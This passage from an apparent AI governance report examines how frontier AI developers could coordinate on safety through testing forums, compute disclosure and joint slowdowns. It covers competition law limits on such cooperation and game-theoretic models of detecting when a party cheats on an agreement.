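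The small number of frontier developers also makes expulsion riskier. Responsible Care had well over 100 members and could have expelled a few without losing its purpose. If six developers have a compute agreement and expel one, the agreement may no longer cover a large part of the chips it was meant to monitor, and the other five may abandon the limit. In a small group, though, everyone notices when a member does nothing. INPO is closest in size, but regulation limited competition between its members, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and engineers.

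Small numbers also make it harder to learn which rules work. King and Lenox had data on thousands of facilities and could still explain only a little of the variation. With six developers and a few years of records, no statistical study could show whether a rule worked or whether the companies would have behaved the same way without it. The founders will have to rely on weaker evidence, such as whether the forum has ever published a result that hurt a powerful member.

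| Design feature | Main evidence | Matters more for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry conditions | Moderate: dirtier companies joined Responsible Care more often | Testing, because a compute agreement needs every large developer, including careless ones |
| Funding and staff | Moderate: economic organisations with better-placed, more independent staff were more often alive, but cause is uncertain | Both |
| Voting | Weak: the survival data omit voting rules, and INPO and FINRA are single cases | Compute monitoring, because members must agree on limits and definitions |
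| Handling of secrets | Weak: INPO's confidential system has lasted, but has no comparison group | Compute monitoring, because logs reveal a company's research plans |
| Publication | Moderate: public emissions data exposed the weakness of Responsible Care | Testing, because customers and other developers can act on results |
| Penalties | Moderate: Responsible Care members improved no faster without them; INPO and FINRA have strong outside backing | Compute monitoring, because cheating brings a larger advantage |
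| Revision of rules | Weak to moderate: successors often replaced technical organisations | Both: tests and compute limits each go out of date |
| Exit | Weak: some withdrawals precede an organisation's death, but cause is uncertain | Compute monitoring, because one large developer can undo the limit by leaving |

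## What competition law allows rival developers to agree

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, prohibits rivals from agreeing to compete less. A forum would bring together the few frontier developers, give each some knowledge of the others' plans, and perhaps ask them all to slow down. Similar coordination in an industry such as cement would lead customers to suspect a cartel.

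The main US rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements between competitors, such as those that fix prices, divide customers or restrict output, are illegal *per se* (in themselves), and judges usually will not consider the companies' reasons for them. Judges assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

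A violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act also requires an agreement. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that a developer that pauses entirely on its own is unlikely to break section 1, even if its rivals then do the same.

The Department of Justice (DOJ), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all sue, and the DOJ can also prosecute crimes. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses. A forum therefore cannot rely on a friendly administration alone for protection.

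### Four activities, from safest to riskiest

| Activity | Possible harm to competition | Likely defence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Large members write tests that keep rivals out | Common tests make models safer and easier to compare | Open membership; published evidence for each requirement |
| Cross-testing | Testers learn a rival's plans or hold up its launch | Outsiders find faults the developer missed | Neutral staff for unreleased models; the developer alone decides on release |
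| Exchange of compute figures | Companies see one another's research effort and ease off together | Auditors need the figures to check a safety commitment | Independent auditor; members see only delayed or aggregated data |
| Agreement to delay or limit development | Customers wait longer for better models | The product is not safe to sell without the delay | Objective trigger; short duration; a legal mandate |

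Agreeing on how to test a model carries the least legal risk, because each company still decides what to build and when to sell it. But aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company helping to set a safety threshold also influences whether a competitor's model meets it.

Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, once abused the process for setting a safety standard. In 1980 a US fire safety association was considering whether to approve plastic conduit in its model code. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote the proposal down, on the grounds that plastic was a fire hazard. A plastic conduit maker sued, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court let stand the verdict against the largest steel conduit maker.

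Developers of closed models could use a forum to exclude open-weight models by requiring that a developer be able to withdraw any model after release, which isn't possible once others have downloaded the weights. There may be a good safety reason for such a rule, so a court would look at how the forum adopted it. The forum could defend the rule more easily if open-weight developers had a vote, it had published its evidence, and it accepted other ways of reaching the same level of safety.

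Cross-testing is riskier, especially for unreleased models. Testers might learn what a rival's model can do and when it will be released, and change their own launch plans or prices in response.

In 2014, the DOJ and FTC stated that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that reports of model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and incidents resemble such exchanges, while discussions of release timing and training investment carry more antitrust risk. The forum's staff could therefore test unreleased models and keep launch dates from the other members. Each developer should also remain free to release a model that fails the tests, because an agreement among members not to sell such models would be an agreement to limit output.

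Offering benefits only to members can also be a problem. Members of Anthropic's consortium, Project Glasswing, get exclusive access to a preview of its Mythos model, which they use to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. According to aicentral, an article in ProMarket argued that this exclusive access could violate section 1. A forum that offered cheaper insurance or early warnings only to its members could face a similar complaint from a company it had turned away, so open admission matters more as membership becomes more valuable.

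Compute figures are more sensitive than test results because verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD) could show rivals how hard each company is pushing its research. If some companies slowed down, the others could see this and slow down too, without any of them having promised to.

US appeals courts have recently reached different results in cases about rivals that give data to a common intermediary. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes two, both about hotel pricing software. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas casino operators. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a case against Atlantic City casino-hotels. The hotels had allegedly supplied current, non-public data, knowing that their competitors did too, and largely followed the software's recommendations. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale*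 (2026) finds that both rulings depended on whether the software pools competitors' non-public information.

AI developers would be sharing data on compute rather than prices, so they have a better case than the Atlantic City hotels. But the ruling in that case shows that handing data to a third party does not by itself protect the companies that share it. Until 2023, US guidance for healthcare companies treated surveys of prices and costs as safe if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed, with none supplying more than 25 per cent of the data. Six AI developers could hire a third party and wait three months, but the largest would probably supply more than 25 per cent.

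Aggregation also makes the figures less useful for verification. Suppose six companies of equal size publish only their average, and it shows 15 per cent of compute going to capabilities research. One company could be using 40 per cent while the other five use 10 per cent each:

(40 + 5 × 10) ÷ 6 = 15.

The auditor could instead tell members only whether each of them had kept to the limit, and members could see the figures months later. However, the argument that auditors need this data to check a limit helps only if the limit itself is lawful.

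### Why a joint slowdown is the hardest case

An agreement to slow development looks like a restriction of output, which courts ordinarily condemn *per se*. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would view the research agreement much more favourably, even if the companies had the same motives.

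The Supreme Court has ruled against agreements that restrict competition even when their defenders cited good motives. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court held the boycott illegal *per se*, however worthy its purpose.

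Developers could argue that safety is part of a product's quality, so a short delay gives customers a better product. This argument works for faults that hurt customers, such as a model that leaks their data, but less well for accidents like the Hugging Face breach, where the victim was not the developer's customer and the model was not yet on sale. Antitrust law has no obvious way to count the benefit of preventing such accidents.

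Felstead applies the law to the four versions of coordinated pausing, in which developers stop related work when one model fails a test. Voluntary pauses without an agreement raise little concern, and legally required pauses do not violate antitrust law. A contract between developers to pause carries considerable antitrust risk. In another version, each developer signs a contract with the same auditor. One developer's failed test still stops the others, but the developers could argue for the rule of reason if the auditor is independent and the tests leave it no discretion. Felstead notes that courts sometimes avoid *per se* treatment when they have little experience with an arrangement, or when a product could not exist without some cooperation.

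Developers might do better to attach a small restriction to a real joint project, because under the ancillary restraints doctrine courts apply the rule of reason to restrictions that support a legitimate collaboration. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* mentions a group of more than 50 chemical companies that share supplier assessments and audits, so shared auditing is not suspicious in itself. By this reasoning, courts might well uphold a rule that members hold back a new model for up to 30 days while the forum tests it. They probably would not uphold a general cap on research compute, because the members could run every test without it.

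### Ways to get legal protection

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) of 1993 guarantees that courts judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the agencies within 90 days of signing also pay only single damages if they lose a suit. If subscribers proved losses of $1 billion, they would normally collect $3 billion, and could take all of it from any one of the companies. Notification would cut the total to $1 billion.

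Holland & Knight calls this protection partial. The act excludes agreements that restrict members' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect the venture's secrets. The act could therefore cover a jointly built set of tests but not a cap on each member's own research. A 2004 amendment extended the act to standards bodies with open and balanced procedures, but not to the companies that take part in them.

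A company can also describe a plan to the DOJ and ask whether the department would challenge it. The department answers in a business review letter, and the FTC issues similar advisory opinions. In 2020, the agencies aimed to answer requests about COVID-19 within seven days. A letter reflects only the agency's current intentions, so states and private plaintiffs can still sue. Courts may find agency guidance persuasive, however, according to Mondaq.

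Only Congress can create a new exemption. In the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, it let companies exchange technical indicators of cyber threats and defensive measures against them, and it set the law to expire after ten years. An exemption for sharing test results could follow this model. An exemption for a slowdown would be much harder to define, because Congress would have to decide how much competition to give up.

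Finally, the government can order or supervise the conduct, but officials' approval does not protect companies unless it has a legal basis. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that government employees had known about their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court held that even tacit approval would have given them no immunity. For the same reason, President Trump's signature on the voluntary White House Accord probably does not protect the six companies if they agree on a joint slowdown.

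The Defense Production Act lets the president authorise companies to make voluntary agreements for national defence under government supervision, and gives them a legal defence against antitrust claims. Before an agreement takes effect, the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose. Medical suppliers used such an agreement in 2020 to coordinate the distribution of protective equipment.

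Companies may also lobby together for a law that binds all of them, because antitrust law protects petitioning the government. In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI and more general pacing of AI development. If Congress passed such a law, companies could obey it without agreeing on anything among themselves.

### The missing guidelines

From 2000 the DOJ and FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" within which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration. In December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them. According to aicentral, the Trump administration asked for public comments on new guidelines in February 2026, and the comment period closed in May. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt*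 (2026) described the agencies as still working on the update, and they do not appear to have published it since.

Even new guidelines might not help a forum much. The main safety zone in the old guidelines covered collaborations with no more than 20 per cent of the market. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, has asked for a threshold of 25 per cent for joint research. A forum of all frontier developers would far exceed either figure, and a forum small enough to qualify would leave out most of the companies whose models matter. AI developers need guidance on what they may do together, whatever their combined market share.

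### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said that the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and that he saw no need for a waiver for those talks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed less than it seemed, because Lehane was defending safety talks, which are probably legal, while Amodei also wanted limits on the pace of development, which would probably break competition law.

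FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson replied on 15 September that, in his personal opinion, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that established companies would be protecting themselves from new competitors. This concern is reasonable because regulation can raise the costs of entering a market, while an exemption reduces rivalry among the companies already in it. But he was objecting to regulation combined with an exemption, and shared testing under existing law would require neither.

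Other current and former officials thought the law already allowed enough cooperation. Jonathan Kanter, who led the DOJ's antitrust division under President Biden, said antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern and said his department was considering whether to update the 2014 cyber statement for AI. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that no company had asked for a meeting as of 17 September.

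The next day, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California. Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and cites no internal documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' support as acceptance. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to after *Professional Engineers*.

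The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and executives can publicly favour the same policy without making one. They must also show that they were harmed. Legal 500 reports that another federal judge recently dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. The *Buist* plaintiffs may find it similarly hard to show what better model they would otherwise have had.

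The suit cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. Even if the suit fails, lawyers may now advise their clients not to ask the government whether a plan is legal, which would leave the law as unclear as before.

By early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Such an exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver Amodei had described. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies have asked whether even limited protection would strengthen the largest developers (PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*). Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

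Neither Congress nor the agencies appear to have acted on the request by early December. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of a panel of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition, given *Professional Engineers*. The Chamber does not name the experts or give exact numbers, so the paper is useful mainly for their arguments.

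### Europe

A US waiver would not protect companies in the European Union, where Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition. The ban also covers "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without a formal agreement. Mayer Brown notes that the European Commission can bring a case over an exchange of information alone, so compute reports could be riskier there than in the United States.

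EU law has no strict equivalent of the US *per se* rule. Companies can defend any restriction by showing that it brings real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition. Developers could defend a joint pause this way, but they would have trouble meeting the last condition if every frontier developer took part.

Companies that break competition law can face large fines and damages claims. In 2020 the European Commission fined several buyers of ethylene, a chemical used in plastics, €260 million for coordinating their price negotiations. Mondaq reports that sellers had claimed more than €10 billion in damages by mid-2026.

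European officials have so far sent mixed signals about pacing. Fladgate reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen plans to invite the main developers to discuss how the EU can support pacing. But the EU's antitrust chief has said competition in AI reduces risk (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

### Is the law or the uncertainty the greater obstacle?

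Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies from cooperating, even if they would win. The benefit of testing is uncertain and shared with rivals, while the companies that took part would bear the cost of a lawsuit. If a company sees a 5 per cent chance of a $3 billion judgment, joining has an expected cost of $150 million before legal fees. On this view, clear guidance would free developers to cooperate in many ways that are already legal.

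Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without a waiver, and the Frontier Model Forum's members share information about threats. Developers seriously worried about such work could have asked for a review letter, but Woodward's remarks suggest that none had even requested a meeting by mid-September.

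Legal uncertainty is a greater obstacle to shared tests and cross-testing than the law itself, though a modest one. A forum could reduce it by publishing its rules and asking for a review letter before it starts. Which obstacle is greater for sharing compute figures depends on what the members want them for. The law itself is the main obstacle to an agreed slowdown. Better guidance would only make it clearer that rivals cannot safely agree to one, and a promise by the agencies not to sue would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. Developers that want a binding joint limit therefore need a statute, a government order or a supervised agreement under the Defense Production Act.

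## Permanent forum or temporary arrangement

Developers that get legal protection for a joint limit still have to decide whether to create a standing forum or sign an ad hoc deal for one model, one test or one year. The choice matters most for promises that a company could break in secret, because the main deterrent to cheating is what the company would lose later.

### Why restraint depends on the future

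Game theorists study such promises as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice in every period. Suppose several developers have agreed to limit their research. Each developer gets a payoff of c in every month that they all comply. A developer that secretly breaks the deal gets a larger monthly payoff, d, for the L months it takes the others to find out. The others then go back to racing, and the developer that broke the deal gets a smaller monthly payoff, p, from then on. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a developer cares about the future. A payoff next month is worth δ times the same payoff today.

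Complying forever is worth

c + δc + δ²c + … = c ÷ (1 − δ).

Breaking the deal brings d for L months and p afterwards, which is worth

[d(1 − δ^L) + pδ^L] ÷ (1 − δ).

The developer therefore complies if c is at least d − δ^L(d − p), or

δ^L ≥ (d − c) ÷ (d − p).

The numerator is a cheating developer's monthly gain before the others notice, and the denominator is how much its payoff falls once they respond. If c = 3, d = 5 and p = 1, the fraction is one half. At δ = 0.9 a month, the others must detect a breach within six months, because 0.9^6 (about 0.53) is above one half and 0.9^7 (about 0.48) is below it. At δ = 0.8, they have three months (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51).

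Few companies are that impatient. At δ = 0.9, a payoff a year away counts for only 28 per cent of its value. But even a patient company has little reason to comply if it expects the deal to collapse anyway. Suppose that each month there is a probability q that the deal ends for some unrelated reason, such as a change of government, and that everyone then races. In the condition above, δ(1 − q) replaces δ. With the same payoffs, the longest detection delay that still deters cheating is:

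| Discount factor per month | Deal certain to last | 5% monthly risk that it ends | 10% monthly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 68 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| 0.95 | 13 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 0.9 | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 0.8 | 3 months | 2 months | 2 months |

A patient company's compliance depends heavily on the stability of the deal, so a forum that helps members settle quarrels without leaving may improve compliance as much as better power meters would. False alarms can also make the deal less stable. With the error rates assumed earlier, a forum of six developers would have about one false alarm a year. If every false alarm ended the deal, false alarms alone would add a monthly risk of collapse of about 8 per cent.

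A known end date can undo the whole deal. Suppose the deal expires after 24 months and detecting a breach takes six. Nobody can punish a breach that begins in the last six months, so each developer expects the others to cheat from month 19. The deal then effectively ends after month 18, so breaches in the six months before that would also go unpunished, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first month. Real companies may not think that far ahead, but the final months are risky even if they don't.

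If p is at least as large as c, no detection delay is short enough to deter cheating, because the fraction is 1 or more and any delay puts δ^L below 1. This happens when a few months of secret research give a cheating developer such a large lead that it prefers the race to the deal. Monitoring alone could not prevent cheating then, whether the forum was permanent or temporary. Members would have to make the secret research physically difficult, for example by limiting the connections between chips.

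*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which discusses a race between states to build AI far more capable than people, disputes the payoffs. It argues that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other does too. In that case d is smaller than c, neither side ever gains by cheating on a partner who complies, and even an end date does not undermine cooperation. Cooperation could then work even if verification were far from perfect. These preferences are plausible for governments that share a strong fear of catastrophe, but less so for a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated and the market is large.

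Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that either view can be right, depending on the risk. In their model, two firms can change their speed of development at any time, and a disaster can end both firms' profits once the more capable firm gets too far ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone), but lasting joint restraint is not. When the risk is high, restraint is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria.

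In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms may restrain themselves without a government or a forum, but in the main version each can see how capable the other's AI is. When firms could hide their internal AI models for a fixed time, restraint became harder to sustain, because a firm that cheated could build a larger lead before its rival responded. A forum would mainly help by shortening the time that models stay hidden.

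### An agreement that needs faster checks every year

In the simple game, a detection delay that works in the first month works forever. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) drops this assumption for a pause between two countries, one six months ahead of the other. If the follower secretly continued from the start of the pause, it would take 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower learns mostly by copying the leader and has less left to copy as the gap closes.

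Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. In Gan's example, where both countries' compute doubles every six months, it needs 8.6 months if it starts after one year and 5.7 months if it starts after two, although the visible gap between the countries' models has not changed. Inspectors have less and less time to find a breach, so monitoring has to become more intensive and expensive. Eventually it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

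In the main example, that point comes at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost prevents the pause from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart its own development after an alarm, the point comes earlier, at month 10.9. Gan chose these inputs for illustration, so the direction of each effect is more credible than the dates. Because growth in compute brings the point closer, an agreement that also limited new chips would delay it.

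At the start of the pause in this model, a 32 per cent chance of catching the follower in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying. But a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, so a government worried about catastrophe would want far more monitoring than deterrence alone requires.

The main example probably makes the agreement look more workable for AI companies than it would be, since the leading companies are closer to one another than Gan's two countries. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much compute could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Between complete equals, Gan's agreement can never start if a six-month lead is decisive, but it lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is 12 months.

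Gan also questions whether the threat to resume racing is believable. If a race would end in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, a leader that discovered a breach would rather keep waiting than resume racing. In that case, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race more survivable. A safety forum therefore needs penalties that do not require anyone to race, such as fines or the loss of chip supplies.

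### The case for permanence

Supporters of a standing forum can argue that developers' restraint needs to be checked repeatedly, that trust and technical knowledge build up over time, and that a crisis leaves no time to set up a new body.

Repeated checks are needed because developers have an incentive to cheat. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race between AI labs and concludes that if they all voluntarily pledged to cut research to the same share, the pledge would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. But a contract can require repeated checks without creating a forum. For example, two companies could hire an auditor for two years and receive monthly reports.

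Such a contract works until it is close to expiring. The companies then have to negotiate a renewal, perhaps when one of them has taken the lead and would like to leave. A forum's rules would still be in force then. This is a good argument for using a forum to limit compute, since a company can break those limits at any time, but a weak one for using it to run pre-release tests, since each new model is tested separately and the testers can finish their work.

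The argument for a permanent forum is stronger on technical knowledge. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the think tank IFP, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) say that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification, even by some optimistic measures. One rack of advanced AI servers can cost more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. Few temporary arrangements could assemble a team of these specialists and its equipment. Verifiers will also have to keep improving their safeguards as companies find ways around them, which a disbanded team cannot do.

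Developers could publish much of what a forum learns, but its most useful records may include customers' transcripts, compute logs and the causes of past false alarms, which nobody can publish. If those records disappear when a temporary arrangement ends, the next auditors will repeat old mistakes.

It is less certain that trust accumulates. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a game in which pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of one and earned more, but it raised the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

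The experimenters had expected players to behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. Those who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later. If developers behave similarly, having checks ready on the first day of a deal could prevent unsafe choices at the start.

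The experiment is weak evidence about companies, which have lawyers, boards and far more at stake. It also suggests that distrust can accumulate as easily as trust. Members that have quarrelled for years in a forum might do better with a new deal among fewer parties. They could still use the same technical staff if those staff had stayed out of the quarrels.

The most disputed argument for a permanent forum is that it could act faster in a crisis. A large training run can finish within weeks or months, while founders of a new body have to hire staff, agree on access and find money. Fist and colleagues warn that "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing, because a reliable international agreement today would probably still depend on large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns.

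*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, replies that inspections would be enough. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's AI companies, with read-only access to code, work logs, internal messages and records of compute use. They could question staff and use AI to search the records for violations. Most companies already collect this information, so the inspectors would need no new technology, and on this view the only obstacle is a lack of political will.

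The commentary points out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads on each other's bases. But under New START those inspectors followed rules that diplomats had already negotiated, and their governments had a standing commission for disputes. Inspectors who arrived at an AI company without such rules could start looking at once, but might spend weeks arguing about what they were allowed to see. The commentary responds to the problem of secrecy by saying that states can easily steal AI companies' secrets anyway, but this is unlikely to persuade a government to hand those secrets over.

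A crisis can also speed up the creation of a forum by supplying the will to act. INPO was founded within months of the Three Mile Island accident, but a forum created this way comes too late for the crisis that prompted it. Even if a forum is already in place, its members may not use it. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes Allan Krass, who wrote about verifying nuclear agreements, as saying that verification can only be a tool for parties that already recognise the danger and have the will to act.

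### The case for ad hoc arrangements

Two companies can begin testing without first agreeing on a constitution, a budget and a director. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results within one summer, while the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI had probably not launched nearly five months after Hassabis made the proposal it grew out of. This advantage shrinks when companies repeat the tests, because they have to negotiate again each time, and OpenAI and Anthropic's attempt at a binding contract seems to have stalled. Their informal exercise went ahead anyway, which supports using ad hoc deals for released models, but few companies would hand over an unreleased model without a contract.

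An ad hoc deal can also be tailored to a specific problem. If two developers find that their agents share a weakness, they can choose tests and experts for that weakness, whereas a forum of six may settle on tests that suit everyone only moderately well. Tailored tests make it harder to compare companies. Such comparisons matter to customers and regulators, but developers that only want to fix a fault before release don't need them.

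Cost depends mostly on how often the parties test. Suppose an ad hoc test costs $8 million, of which $5 million goes on negotiation and software that a forum would pay for only once. The forum spends $20 million a year on permanent staff and $3 million on each test. The two cost the same at four tests a year:

8 × 4 = 20 + 3 × 4 = 32.

Two companies that test each other once a year would pay a total of $16 million without a forum and $26 million with one. For six companies with two new models each, the 12 tests would cost $96 million without a forum and $56 million with one. These figures are invented, but real costs would probably also be lower with ad hoc deals between two companies and with a forum for the whole industry.

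Large developers could easily afford either a permanent forum or a temporary arrangement. Fist and colleagues recommend a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the US government's testing centre. That is about 0.5% of Anthropic's annual compute spending at its rate for the first half of 2026. Cost matters more to small developers. It also matters in Gan's model, where expensive monitoring can use up everything the parties gain from cooperation.

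A temporary deal gives its members less time to capture it and fewer chances to collude than a permanent forum does. A bad deal also expires, while members who have captured a forum have every reason to keep it going. Fist and colleagues want governments to avoid creating any regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. But a private deal between two rivals may have no independent staff present and leave no public record, which makes collusion easier to hide. Whether a forum is safer depends on how independent its staff are.

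Finally, the parties to an ad hoc deal can drop a method that no longer works. In Gan's example, a rule requiring inspectors to find any breach within a year works at the start of the pause. If the follower begins cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower has already overtaken the leader. A forum that could not tighten its rules would leave its members exposed while assuring them that they were safe.

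Permanent institutions can revise their methods. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how Chinese regulators have built, over four years, a flexible and constantly evolving system for registering and testing AI models. But a regulator can impose a new test, so this example applies only to a forum whose staff can change tests on their own authority.

Events so far do not settle whether a forum should be permanent. OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 exercise showed that rivals can start shared testing without a forum, but they have not repeated it. The government institutes' Network has a standing membership but has published no joint exercise since July 2025. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 lasted three days, so a forum could have helped only by setting containment rules beforehand.

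### A permanent staff with temporary agreements

Developers could make the technical staff permanent and let the agreements expire, since the arguments for permanence mostly concern staff, equipment and records, while those for ad hoc deals mostly concern commitments and membership. The staff would maintain the test software, the conversion rates between chips and a list of approved auditors. Companies would sign an agreement covering one model or one year, and the staff would carry it out. In the repeated game, this shortens the detection delay starting on the first day of each new deal, without requiring any company to join permanently.

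Fist and colleagues propose something close to this, an AI Verification Consortium led jointly by CAISI and industry. It would decide what might need to be verified under future agreements, pay technical teams, and provide hardware on which they could build verification devices and try to break them. It would also run prize competitions and coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre. AI companies could use it to discuss verification regularly without having to accept any limit on their research.

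The consortium could run on donations alone, but Fist and colleagues think the US government's involvement will probably be crucial to bring in the main companies and establish what an international agreement would require. They concede that this involvement might make other governments trust the technology less, but consider speed more important. That priority is reasonable for agreements among American companies but a serious problem for an agreement with China, because the devices are useless if the Chinese government refuses to accept their readings. Fist and colleagues suggest that the two governments discuss early on which technologies each would use.

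Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wants to end with a permanent International AI Agency but would also start with technical work. Governments would first evaluate models together through their institutes' Network, then agree on safeguards at summits, monitor compliance, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. Countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips, which would give them a strong reason to join.

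Belfield expected this to take years or decades, but thought each structure would create pressure to close loopholes and agree on common standards. The Network's silence since July 2025 counts against that expectation. A technical staff with no agreements to carry out may also lose its funding, or start promoting agreements to justify its existence. Until there are agreements to carry out, regularly testing released models would keep the staff busy and their skills current.

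### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends an agreement on a set date unless the parties renew it. It makes joining less daunting and forces members to review rules that may be out of date. The known end date weakens the agreement, but only slightly if members expect to renew. If they decide once a year and each expects a 90 per cent chance of renewal, the average risk that the agreement ends is under 1 per cent a month. With δ = 0.9 in the earlier example, the others could then still take six months to detect a breach.

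The members should decide on renewal at least one detection delay before the deal expires. If they decide not to renew, they can then agree on a date when everyone resumes work openly, instead of each guessing when the others will start in secret. The auditors should check most often in those last months.

In Gan's model, an end date can also help. A follower that starts cheating near the end of a pause has too little time to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. In the version with half the monitoring cost, this is true from month 31.8 of a 36-month pause. The simple game gives the opposite result because a developer that cheats in it gains from every extra month of research, whereas Gan's follower gains only by overtaking the leader. AI companies profit from small leads too, so the simple game is probably the better guide for them.

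The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the compute disclosures described earlier, has proposed an agreement with a planned end. Its "Plan A", as Gan summarises it, would have the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. That is far longer than the agreement in Gan's main example, which can hold for 18.9 months. If both countries also did the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it, that agreement would last 25.5 months. A five-year pause would also need other measures, such as much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips.

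### Bodies that a trigger activates

Governments and companies could also agree in advance on a body that starts work only if a specified event occurs. They would name its staff, write its access rules and set aside its budget, then leave it inactive until that happens. Fist and colleagues favour "if-then" rules of this kind for slowing research, though not necessarily with a separate body. The triggers they give as illustrations include an unusually fast improvement in models, a series of incidents that causes a certain amount of harm, and an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption.

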